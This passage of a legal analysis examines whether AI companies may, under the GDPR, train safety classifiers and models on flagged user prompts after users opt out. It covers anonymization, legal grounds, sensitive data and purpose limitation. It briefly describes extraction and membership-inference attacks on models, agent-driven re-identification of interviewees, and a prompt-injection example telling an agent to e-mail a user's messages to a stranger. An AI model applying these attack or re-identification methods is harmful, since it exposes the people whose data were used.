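Other evidence comes from Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they work with AI. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent internet access and found that it could re-identify participants "at high precision", meaning that most of the identities it proposed were correct, and that it did work that would take a human investigator hours. An agent can achieve high precision by answering only in easy cases, so this result does not mean that it could identify most participants.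 *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also covers re-identifying people in this dataset.

Removing direct identifiers is not enough to anonymize some conversations. How often it fails for flagged prompts is unknown, and outsiders would need the companies' logs to measure it. Flagged prompts could be easier to trace than average if they come from people in specialized jobs, or harder if they are short attacks copied from the internet.

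Because the legal test depends partly on available technology, data that are anonymous today can become personal data later. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification and recommends that organizations reassess the risk periodically. A company that keeps a training set for years should therefore not rely on a single check at the start.

### Is the trained model personal data?

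Even if the company deletes the whole dataset after training, the model might retain some of the information. Regulators have disagreed about whether this makes the model itself personal data.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper from the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, argues that large language models do not store personal data, so merely storing such a model is not processing under the GDPR. Its reason, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), is that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

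On this view, as the legal site datenrecht.ch explains, people have rights over the data that go into an AI system and come out of it, but not over the model itself. Training on personal data still has to comply with the GDPR, but unlawful training does not automatically make it unlawful to use the resulting model.

In December 2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the general claim that models contain no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland's data protection authority, it said that a model's parameters may "absorb" information from the training data, even though they look nothing like the original text, and that authorities should therefore assess each model individually. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model or obtain it through queries,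 even by accident.

Both sides accept that a chatbot can output personal data, but they disagree about whether the model contained the data before anyone asked. In favor of Hamburg's view, a model's parameters contain no record that anyone can look up under a person's name. But if a short query reliably produces a patient's diagnosis, how the model encodes it hardly matters to the patient. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also emphasized in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

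The EDPB's opinion carries more weight in practice because national authorities are expected to take the utmost account of it, but it does not bind the Court of Justice, which could still adopt Hamburg's view.

### Chatbots and small classifiers

The EDPB's test could give different results for a chatbot and a small safety classifier, even if a company trains both on the nurse's prompt.

The chatbot's main weakness is training-data extraction. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it sometimes memorizes a passage instead of learning a general pattern. An attacker can have the model generate large amounts of text, or give it the beginning of a passage, and look for continuations to which it assigns unusually high probability. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), which the EDPB cites, recovered hundreds of verbatim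 passages from OpenAI's early GPT-2 model. They included names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document.

Those results are old and concern general training on web text. The risk from safety training depends partly on the training method. When developers teach a chatbot to refuse, they often train it to predict only the refusal, not the user's message. The chatbot is then less likely to memorize the patient's name, unless the refusal repeats it.

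A classifier that outputs only a score cannot write out the prompt, but it may still be open to membership inference, in which an attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. One way is to train similar models with and without the text, see how each group scores it, and compare the target model's score with both groups:

Λ = P(score | text in training data) / P(score | text not in training data)

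If Λ is well above 1, the text was probably in the training data. For a safety classifier, that fact alone could be sensitive, because if the company took all its harmful examples from flagged chats, a successful attack would suggest that it had flagged this one. But the attacker would already need a copy of the chat, and would often see only whether the system blocked a request, not the exact score.

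Researchers have extracted information about training data from classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2017) found that models trained on hospital discharge records, among other data, could be vulnerable to attacks that infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used a face-recognition system's confidence scores to reconstruct recognizable faces. Each category in that system was a person, whereas a safety classifier sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". The same method would therefore be more likely to produce a typical harmful request than the patient's name, but this is an inference from how the attack works, not a test result.

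The classifier's size also matters. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the evidence that authorities should look for. The probe that Wu and Wei trained had 100,352 weights. Trained on 100,000 conversations, it would have about one weight per conversation, far too few to store all the text, though it could still react differently to a few unusual examples. A much larger classifier built from a language model offers less reassurance.

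The EDPB also says authorities may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. A safety classifier falls between the two, because the company keeps the classifier's weights private but anyone who uses the chatbot can probe its decisions. The company also has to document its tests, and passing them is evidence of resistance only to the kinds of attack it tried.

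The EDPB's 2026 draft suggests a more direct check. A company can train one version of a model with a person's record and another without it, then test whether anyone can learn more about the person from the first. If classifiers trained with and without the nurse's prompt revealed equally little about the patient, that would support treating the classifier as anonymous with respect to the patient. Repeating this for every person in a large training set would take a lot of computing, which is one reason developers use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model.

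## What legal ground could permit the training?

Legitimate interests is the most plausible legal ground for training on a flagged prompt after the user has opted out. It could cover training a safety classifier on carefully edited attacks, but is much less likely to cover using the same prompts to improve the main model in general. A prompt that reveals someone's health, politics or sexuality also needs an exception under Article 9, which is often harder to find.

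Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, and a company needs at least one for each purpose. Scanning the nurse's message for misuse and training on it later are different purposes, so a ground that covers the scan does not automatically cover the training.

### Consent, contract and legal obligation

Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A user who has switched off training has refused consent. The company might argue that the nurse agreed to the safety exception by accepting the terms of service, but Article 7 requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. The argument is slightly stronger when a user presses a feedback button, because that is a deliberate act, but the user would still need to know that it permits training. In either case, the patient in Ghent has not agreed to anything.

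A user's refusal to consent does not rule out the other legal grounds for training. A setting that is on by default does not obtain valid consent, because silence and inactivity do not count. A company that trains on the chats of people who never touched the setting is therefore already relying on another ground. But in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of personal data for targeted advertising, the Court of Justice held that the other grounds must be interpreted narrowly when valid consent is missing.

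The contract ground covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Wery (2026) explains in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the processing must be objectively necessary for the service. Checking the nurse's message before answering might meet that standard, but training a future classifier on the message does not, because the assistant can answer without that training. The patient also has no contract with the company.

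A legal obligation can be fairly general, but it must come from EU law or the law of a member state. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that the duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, can support processing that is necessary and proportionate. AI safety statutes may create comparable duties, but a duty to reduce risks does not necessarily require a company to train on real users' prompts.

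Anthropic also lists vital interests as a ground for preventing abuse. That ground fits an emergency, such as a user threatening to kill someone, much better than it fits routine training.

### The legitimate-interests test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to meet three conditions, which the board set out in final form on November 10 in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026):

1. The company or a third party pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than hypothetical.
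2. The company needs the personal data for that interest and could not reasonably achieve it just as effectively by less intrusive means.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override the company's interest.

The company should carry out and document this assessment before training. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* reports that most of the organizations in a collection of past cases had trouble meeting the third condition.

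The "interest" in this test is the broader benefit the company seeks, while the purpose is its specific reason for using the data. For example, a company's interest might be to keep its assistant from helping poisoners, and its purpose might be to train a classifier on prompts. France's data protection authority, CNIL, uses the same distinction. Its *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* says that an interest may be presumed legitimate if it is manifestly lawful, clearly defined and real.

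CNIL published recommendations on legitimate interest in June 2025. Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest* reports that the authority sees it as the most likely legal basis for AI developers because consent is difficult to obtain. This reasoning is weaker for chats, because an AI company can easily ask its own users for consent, and those who opted out have already refused.

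The final EDPB guidelines seem somewhat more favorable to companies than the 2024 consultation version, under which a company could count a safeguard in its favor only if the safeguard went beyond what the GDPR required. Wery reads the final text as also letting companies count required safeguards and the benefits of the processing. He argues that authorities should not replace a company's reasonable assessment with their own, but considers the limits of that restraint unresolved. Those limits could decide a case about flagged prompts, where the outcome depends more on judgment than on fixed rules.

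### Is blocking harmful answers a form of network security?

Two GDPR recitals offer AI companies some support. Recital 47 recognizes a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud, and Recital 49 does the same for network and information security. Recital 49 covers a system's ability to resist accidents and malicious actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. Its examples include unauthorized access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks.

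Some flagged prompts fit this description well. If a web page contains hidden instructions telling an AI agent to send the user's e-mails to a stranger, the attack threatens the confidentiality of data in the ordinary sense. The nurse's question does not fit, because answering it would not involve anyone breaking into a system, and any harm would happen on a hospital ward.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety rules, are harder to classify. A company could argue that a jailbreak attacks the integrity of its service by defeating a built-in control. But the attacker often gets only an answer, and no one's data are taken. This second view fits the recital's examples better.

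The fraud recital also fits only some flagged prompts. In 2024, the EDPB described fraud as intentional deception to obtain an advantage that a person is not entitled to, or to obtain it unlawfully. This arguably covers someone who pretends to be a toxicologist to get a poison recipe, but not someone who asks for the recipe openly.

Most safety classifiers therefore serve a wider interest than network security or fraud prevention. That interest can still qualify as legitimate, because the GDPR does not limit legitimate interests to a fixed list. The EDPB's discussion of fraud also mentions a service provider's interest in making sure that customers do not misuse the service, which closely matches the purpose of these classifiers.

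Online platforms offer a useful comparison. According to a consultation report by the EDPB (2026), the board's guidelines on the DSA accept that legitimate interests may support a platform's voluntary investigations to detect illegal content, and respondents welcomed this position. The comparison is limited because AI companies also block many questions that are legal to ask, and because detecting content is different from training on it.

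A company that can call its purpose "security" must still meet the other two conditions. Meta argued that it needed data from outside Facebook partly to keep the network secure. The Court of Justice required an examination of whether those data were necessary for that purpose and whether less intrusive means would work just as well. The EDPB warned in 2024 that security does not justify excessive processing, and pointed to earlier concerns about firewalls and spam filters that inspect the content of people's communications.

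### Training a classifier that blocks attacks

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier to recognize requests for help with poisoning and is considering the nurse's prompt for the training set.

The company can probably meet the first condition. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists detecting fraudulent content or behavior and improving threat detection in an information system as possible legitimate interests. The attacks are also real, so the interest is not hypothetical.

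The company needs to describe its interest precisely. In one of the EDPB's examples, a neighborhood watch group wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society" without naming a specific safety problem, and the board considers this too vague to assess. Anthropic's stated purpose of advancing "AI safety research" could face the same objection unless the company specifies the research in its internal assessment.

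A company should also rely mainly on its own interest. OpenAI's European policy refers to the interests of "broader society", but the 2024 version of the EDPB's guidelines distinguishes the interests of specific third parties from those of the wider community, and places the wider community's interests mainly under the grounds for legal duties and public tasks. A company can avoid this problem by relying on its own interest in preventing its product from being used for poisonings, even though the public benefits too.

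Necessity is harder to show. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that real attacks are useful for training, but the EDPB says that usefulness is not enough. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers without production data, which weakens any company's claim that it needs its users' prompts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, suggests considering synthetic data before collecting anything. The draft concerns scraped web pages, but its reasoning also applies to chats.

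Whether the training is necessary depends largely on how well the alternative has to work. The EDPB asks whether it would work "just as effectively". In *Huber*, a 2008 case about a central register used by German immigration authorities, Advocate General Poiares Maduro took a stricter view of necessity, arguing that an alternative only has to perform adequately, even if the register is more effective. His opinion advised the Court of Justice but did not bind it.

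The two standards can lead to different results in the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of which are attacks. Suppose a classifier trained on synthetic data catches 93% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Adding real flagged prompts to the training data improves these figures to 95% and 0.8%, so the second classifier catches 20 more attacks and makes 1,998 fewer false flags. This would help the company under the EDPB's standard, because the synthetic data was not as effective. Under Maduro's standard, an authority could reply that 93% is adequate. The figures are invented, but a company can produce real ones by training its classifier both ways. Without them, it is largely guessing that it needs the flagged prompts.

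The company also has to explain why it needs prompts from people who have opted out, when it already receives flagged prompts from users who allow training. Its best answer is that an attacker could otherwise keep a new method out of the training set just by opting out. This is a serious argument for training on confirmed attacks, but a poor one for training on the nurse's prompt, unless the company can show that wrongly flagged users who opt out ask different questions from those who don't.

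The necessity test also applies to the contents of each prompt. A classifier can learn to recognize a question about a lethal dose without the patient's name, so the original text probably fails the test even if an edited copy would pass.

The third condition requires the company to weigh its interest against the interests of everyone whose data it uses. The weight of the company's interest depends on the harm it wants to prevent. The EDPB said in 2024 that a company relying on fraud prevention should be trying to stop fraud of substantial importance. By analogy, preventing mass poisoning should count for far more than preventing crude jokes. A single assessment covering every kind of flag would therefore be hard to defend.

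The nurse has an interest in controlling what happens to the conversation, and expressed it by switching off training. People who worry about being flagged may also stop asking legitimate questions about drugs or abuse. Much of this chilling effect probably comes from the scanning, which would continue without the training. The nurse could also benefit, because a classifier trained on its own mistakes might stop blocking clinical questions. The EDPB allows companies to take such benefits into account.

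Users' reasonable expectations are a weak point in the company's case. Many users of an AI assistant probably expect the company to check for misuse, but fewer would expect it to train on their prompts after they have switched training off. According to the EDPB, a use does not become reasonably expected just because a privacy policy discloses it or because it is common in the industry. A switch that appears to control training gives users reason to expect that turning it off will stop the training.

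The patient needs separate consideration because, unlike the nurse, they have no relationship with the company, had no chance to read the policy and did not choose to type anything. The EDPB warns companies not to assume that everyone affected has the same interests. The warning also matters for children, whose interests should generally prevail if they conflict with the company's. Sometimes the interests of children and the company coincide, for instance when a classifier protects children from sexual exploitation.

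If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards and assess the training again. It could remove identifying details, cut the link to the account and delete the text soon after training. The EDPB's 2024 version also suggests letting people object without having to meet the usual legal conditions. An opt-out that covered flagged chats would be such a safeguard, but the safety exception excludes those chats from the opt-out.

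A company could reasonably conclude that it may train a classifier on an edited prompt if a reviewer has confirmed the prompt as an attack and the company's own tests show a clear benefit. The case for training on even an edited copy of the nurse's prompt is weaker, because the prompt was harmless and the nurse refused to allow training. These conclusions are inferences from the general test, and a regulator could weigh the same facts differently.

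### Improving the main model in general

Now suppose the company wants to use the same prompts to make its main model more knowledgeable and pleasant to talk to.

The first condition is easy to meet. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible legitimate interest. In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), which involved a Dutch tennis association and the transfer of personal data to a provider of casino games, the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is not contrary to law. Earlier, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the court said it could not rule out from the outset that product improvement was a legitimate interest.

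The company would struggle to show that flagged prompts from people who have opted out are necessary for general improvement. It can instead use chats from users who allow training, as well as licensed and synthetic data. It cannot argue here that attackers would opt out to avoid detection, since the purpose is no longer to catch them. It would have to show that this small and unusual set of conversations adds something that its other data lack.

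The balance is also worse than for a classifier. Discussing the Facebook case, the EDPB considers that users of a social network cannot reasonably expect it to use the data at issue for product improvement. Those data included detailed information about people's activity on and off the network, linked to their accounts. Text typed into a chatbot is more closely connected to improving that chatbot, so the comparison is imperfect. But the nurse has expressly refused this use, and the main model is more likely than a classifier to reveal the text to strangers.

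In *Tennisbond*, the court said that the balance should also take account of possible harm after the data reach the recipient, such as gambling addiction among people whose details go to a casino operator. For a public chatbot, the comparable harm is what could happen to the patient if the model revealed the diagnosis.

General improvement therefore probably fails at the second condition, and would have difficulty with the third.

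Teaching the main model to refuse a new attack is closer to the classifier case, because it has a specific protective purpose. The company would have to explain why a separate classifier would not be enough, for example by showing that the model refuses attacks that the classifier misses. It would also need to test whether the model could reproduce the prompts. Even if a privacy policy permits training on flagged chats for several purposes, the company still has to assess each purpose separately.

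### Health, politics and sexuality

Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, political opinions, religion, sex life and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so a company that meets the three conditions above for a prompt with health information still needs one of those exceptions.

Article 9 of the GDPR defines sensitive data broadly. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive even if the information they reveal is wrong and the company was not looking for it. The EDPB concludes that the classification depends on whether someone could objectively infer sensitive information from the data. If a user asks how to hide signs of an eating disorder, the company cannot avoid Article 9 by pointing out that the user might not have one.

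None of the exceptions fits ordinary training on flagged prompts well. A user who has opted out has not given explicit consent, and neither has a patient whom nobody asked. A private chat is not information that the person has manifestly made public. The exception for legal claims does not normally cover training a classifier. The exceptions for substantial public interest, public health and scientific research depend on EU or national law, so a company cannot create them in its privacy policy. Anthropic cites scientific research as a ground for training, but that does not meet this requirement by itself.

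EU lawmakers have allowed the use of sensitive data for a specific technical purpose before, in the AI Act's rules on detecting and correcting bias in high-risk AI systems. Blocking attacks is a different purpose, so a company could not simply rely on those rules.

The Court of Justice held in the Facebook case that even one sensitive item makes a whole dataset count as sensitive, in particular if the company collects the data as a block and cannot separate the items at that point. One patient's diagnosis could therefore bring a whole batch of flagged chats under Article 9. A company that filters out sensitive conversations as it collects them has a better argument that the rest is ordinary data.

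Filtering could deal with the nurse's prompt, but it works poorly when the classifier's subject is itself sensitive. A self-harm classifier needs examples about mental health, one for violent extremism needs examples that may reveal political or religious beliefs, and one for sexual content may learn from people's descriptions of their own sex lives. Filtering out the sensitive subject would remove what the classifier is supposed to learn. The company could instead anonymize the examples or write synthetic ones, so that they no longer concern an identifiable person.

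### Does an attack label create criminal-offence data?

Article 10 allows a private company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorizes the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. Neither a company's terms of service nor its legitimate interests can replace that authorization.

On a narrow reading of the term, a flag is not offence data. It records that a prompt may have broken a company's rules, and many of those rules prohibit things that are legal. Trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards, for example, is not necessarily a crime. A training label also describes a piece of text, and a "1" for harmful is not an accusation that anyone committed a specific offence. Most flags may be wrong, so treating them all as records of offences would overstate their seriousness.

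On a broad reading of Article 10, some flags are offence data even without a court judgment, because the article refers to offences as well as convictions. A company that marks an account as having requested child sexual abuse material or help with bank fraud has recorded a suspicion that an identifiable person committed a crime. A mistaken label would harm an innocent user more than a correct one would harm a guilty user. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice did not require sensitive information to be accurate for Article 9 to apply. A court could extend that reasoning to Article 10, though that would be a further step.

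The narrow reading is more convincing for a general label such as "jailbreak attempt", especially if the training copy has no link to an account, while the broad reading is stronger for a label that names a specific crime and stays linked to a user. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping legal accusations out of their training labels, because a classifier can learn just as well from "requests a lethal dose" as from "attempted murder".

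When a company relying on legitimate interests emphasizes that it is fighting crime, its interest sounds weightier, but its labels look more like offence data. Fighting crime may not even qualify as a legitimate interest. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that collecting and sharing data to help authorities prevent, detect and prosecute crimes is not, in principle, a legitimate interest for a commercial company, because it is unrelated to the company's business. The EDPB accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes it occasionally comes across, but not in systematically collecting data in case the police want it. A company can avoid much of this problem by relying instead on its interest in preventing misuse of its own product.

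### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that covers AI training, sensitive data and the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on it on February 11, 2026. Companies cannot use a proposal as a legal ground, and the EDPB's guidelines of November 2026 still apply the three conditions in the existing Article 6(1)(f).

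For flagged prompts, a new definition of personal data could matter more than a new rule on AI training. If a prompt fell outside the definition, the company would not need a ground under Article 6 or an exception under Article 9 to train on it.

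## Is training a safety system compatible with the purpose of the chat?

Training a detector on an edited attack can be compatible with the purpose of the chat the attack came from. The case for compatibility is weaker when the use is less closely related to protecting the service, and general improvement of the main model is probably incompatible if the user has opted out. These conclusions are inferences, because the closest ruling concerns customer records at a Hungarian internet provider.

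Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and rules out later uses that are incompatible with them. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*, the Court of Justice said that a company has to identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly. Compatibility matters only if the new purpose differs from the original ones.

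An AI company may be able to avoid the compatibility test if its privacy policy already announces training on flagged chats, because it can argue that training was one of its purposes from the start. But the announced purpose still has to be specific, and a regulator might doubt that it is explicit if the settings page leads users to think they have switched training off. The argument also fails for uses that the company added to its policy after collecting the chats. Anthropic's early policy mentioned detecting violations and enforcing its rules, so the company did not collect chats from that time for "AI safety research".

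A compatible use can still be unlawful. Recital 50 says that such a use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, warn against confusing compatibility with lawfulness. The company has to check that the original legal basis also suits the new use. A company that relied on its contract to answer the nurse would still need to rely on legitimate interests for the training.

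### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR applies when a company wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither the person's consent nor a law that authorizes the use. It lists five factors to consider, but others can matter too.

The first is the link between the purposes. The nurse typed the question to get an answer, and the company wants to train a detector so that its assistant answers safely in future. The two purposes concern the same service, but the training mostly benefits other users.

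The next factor is the context, including the relationship between the person and the company. Conversations with an assistant can feel private, and the nurse switched off training. Both facts count against the company. The patient has no relationship with the company.

The nature of the data also matters, especially if they include health information or relate to criminal offences. This factor probably weighs more heavily against training on flagged prompts than on ordinary ones, because classifiers look for subjects such as drugs, self-harm and violence.

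The possible consequences are worse if the company builds a chatbot that could repeat the patient's diagnosis than if it builds a detector that outputs only a score.

The company has the most control over the last factor, safeguards. The article's examples are encryption and pseudonymization. Keeping the text out of any model that writes for the public would also help.

Article 6(4) gives no method for weighing the factors. According to the Court of Justice, they reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and ensure that the new use does not depart from people's legitimate expectations.

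### The forgotten test database

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a technical failure affected a server, it created a test database and copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers. It did not delete the copy after correcting the errors.

On September 23, 2019, Digi learned that an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, had accessed data about roughly 322,000 people. The hacker sent Digi one line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach to Hungary's data protection authority.

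The authority found that Digi had violated purpose limitation and storage limitation by keeping identifiable data for nearly 18 months without a purpose. It fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the two principles.

Digi argued that the purpose had not changed, because it had created the copy to secure access to subscribers' data until it corrected the errors. The authority considered testing and error correction a separate purpose. The Court of Justice found a specific link between that work and the original purpose, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts. Errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had signed up for. The court also considered that customers could expect this use of their data. It saw nothing in the file to suggest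 that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Hungarian court to check those points.

Purpose limitation therefore allowed the test database, provided its use was compatible under the five factors, but storage limitation barred Digi from keeping it longer than the tests and corrections required. Digi said it had left the copy in place by mistake, which the court considered irrelevant.

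Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that in March 2023 the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation but let the one on storage limitation stand. The authority then imposed a new fine of 80 million forints, which also reflected Digi's poor security. Halász says the Budapest court thought that meeting even one of the factors in Article 6(4) might be enough. An AI company would be unwise to rely on that, because the Court of Justice told national courts to take account of all five factors and the circumstances of the case.

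### How far the comparison with Digi goes

When an AI company copies a flagged prompt into a training set, the copying is further processing, as it was when Digi filled the test database. Like Digi, the company can argue that it is maintaining the service.

The argument works best for false flags. When a classifier blocks a nurse's legitimate question, the error harms the service the nurse signed up for, and using the question to correct it closely resembles Digi's repair work. The argument is weaker for real attacks, because nothing is wrong with the service from the attacker's point of view and the company trains on the attack to protect other people. The company could reply that its terms forbid misuse, so stopping misuse is part of performing the contract. That is plausible, but the court did not decide the point in *Digi*.

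Under the necessity condition for legitimate interests, a confirmed attack is easier to justify as training material than a harmless question, but the reverse is true under the compatibility test. Every prompt has to pass both tests, so a company cannot rely only on the easier one.

Training a safety system on the nurse's prompt also differs from what Digi did in important ways. The nurse refused this use, and nothing in the judgment suggests that Digi's customers did. The prompt contains a stranger's diagnosis, while Digi's subscriber records were apparently not sensitive. Digi could also finish its task and remove the copied data by deleting the database. An adaptive safety system needs new examples for as long as attackers change their methods, and deleting the training set does not undo the training.

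*Digi* therefore gives good support to a company that copies some wrongly blocked prompts, fixes its filter and deletes the copies. It gives much less support to a permanent collection of flagged chats.

### From blocking a request to improving the model

A use is harder to call compatible the further it is from answering the nurse safely. The table shows how the five factors might apply if the nurse has opted out of training. The assessments are inferences and assume that the company did not announce the use clearly enough to make it an original purpose.

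| Use of the flagged prompt | Link to the chat | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking this request | Part of providing the service safely | Yes |
| Enforcing the rules against this account | Close, because the rules govern the chat | Probably |
| Training a detector | Fairly close, but mainly serves other chats | Arguable, if the company edits the text |
| Training the main model to refuse | Similar, with more risk of disclosure | Doubtful |
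| Safety research | Depends on the project | Doubtful, unless it is genuine scientific research |
| Improving general capability | Little beyond the shared product | Probably not |

A use can be closely linked to the purpose of the chat and still harm the user. Enforcement is near the top of the table, but the nurse can lose an account because of it, while training a detector might not noticeably affect the nurse. A company that bans people based on an automated flag could therefore have trouble with the fourth factor, even though most users would expect it to enforce its rules.

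Compatibility first becomes doubtful when the company uses the nurse's prompt to train a detector, because that use no longer serves the nurse's own chat and the nurse has opted out of training. The company can argue that the nurse opted out of improving the product, not of keeping it safe. But that argument requires the nurse to have known that the setting made this distinction. A short notice beside the setting would support the argument better than a sentence deep in the privacy policy.

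Teaching the main model to refuse has the same protective aim but a higher risk of disclosure. The company can reduce this risk by training only on the refusal, or by having someone write a new attack that uses the same trick without the nurse's words. If the new attack contains nothing about the nurse or the patient, it might not be personal data. Without such measures, the company would struggle to justify using a prompt that includes a diagnosis in this way.

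*Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions, asks for a specific purpose at each stage of an AI system's life. For example, training a general language model, fine-tuning it on old recruitment data and using it to screen applicants are three purposes. A company would depart from this approach if it called everything in the table "operating a safe assistant" to avoid distinguishing between purposes. The guidance doesn't bind private companies, but it applies a principle that the GDPR shares.

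### Is "AI safety research" specific enough?

"AI safety research" is probably too broad a purpose on its own, because users cannot predict from it what kind of study their chats will be used in.

The EDPS accepts that a precise purpose is harder to define while a model is still in development, but it expects developers to specify the type of model, its expected functions and whatever else they know about how people will use it. A company that trains a classifier for poisoning requests has all of this information.

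Scientists have a little more freedom under the EDPB's draft guidelines. Someone who stores data for future scientific research may name an area of research if the exact projects are not yet known, but may not store the data for "generic scientific research purposes". The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) includes the example of a network of hospitals that asks patients for consent to research in specified medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews each project, and the consent lasts five years.

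"AI safety research" is closer in breadth to "medicine" than to a discipline such as cardiology. A narrower purpose, such as "research on detecting requests for help with poisoning", would be much easier to defend. The hospitals also asked their patients for permission, while Anthropic does not ask its users when it applies its safety exception.

### Does the research presumption cover a company's work?

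Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller adopts the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires. A company whose work qualifies does not need to assess the five factors.

In April 2026, the EDPB proposed six factors for deciding what qualifies:

1. The researchers follow a methodical and systematic approach.
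2. They adhere to the ethical standards of their field.
3. Others can check and criticize the work, and the researchers share their results.
4. The researchers are qualified and work independently.
5. The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing.
6. It could contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

If a project meets all six, the board presumes it is scientific research. Otherwise the company has to show why it should still count.

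Commercial companies can qualify. In one of the board's examples, a hypothetical start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university. It obtains outside funding, submits the project for ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. It may still use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyzes its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. This analysis does not qualify, because marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results and the only aim is commercial.

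Routine retraining of a safety classifier falls between these examples. It can be methodical, and protecting people from poisoning serves the public better than a marketing plan does. But the company usually sets the question, keeps the prompts and many of the results secret, and wants a working product. Retraining would probably fail the third and fourth factors, and possibly the second. The factsheet suggests that organizations ask whether they are adding to society's knowledge or doing "purely an internal data analytics exercise", and the second description fits weekly retraining better.

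A study of new jailbreak methods has a better claim to the presumption of compatibility if qualified researchers choose the question, an ethics board reviews the plan and the company lets them publish unwelcome results. The presumption would then cover the study, but not necessarily the use of the same prompts in a product. The EDPB says that the ordinary compatibility test applies when someone reuses research data for a purpose other than research. If the company later trains its live classifier on the prompts, it probably has to apply the five factors of that test.

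The presumption does not replace the legal ground or the Article 9 exception that the company needs.

There is a serious case for a broader reading of "scientific research". Recital 159 of the GDPR says the term should be interpreted broadly, and mentions technological development and privately funded research but not peer review or independence. Privacy Next's *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data* stress that the concept had stayed largely unchanged for years, and that lawmakers recognized the economic as well as the social value of research.

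The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has already moved some way in this direction. McCann FitzGerald's *What counts as ‘scientific research’ under the GDPR?* points out that the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2020 opinion contrasted research for society's benefit with work that primarily serves private interests, a contrast the EDPB did not adopt in full. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines*, the United Kingdom goes further and covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not.

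Even on a broad reading, "research" probably does not include all product development. Nearly every software company tests ideas on user data, so if all product development counted as research, purpose limitation would restrict these companies very little.

The Digital Omnibus could settle part of this dispute. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that it would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* says the Commission's proposal would also confirm that further processing for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the idea of a harmonized definition.

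The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so their version would not take flagged prompts outside the law by changing that definition. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* urged lawmakers to define research by its nature and methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. A company retraining a classifier could more easily meet a definition based on innovation.

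### When the prompt comes from a business customer

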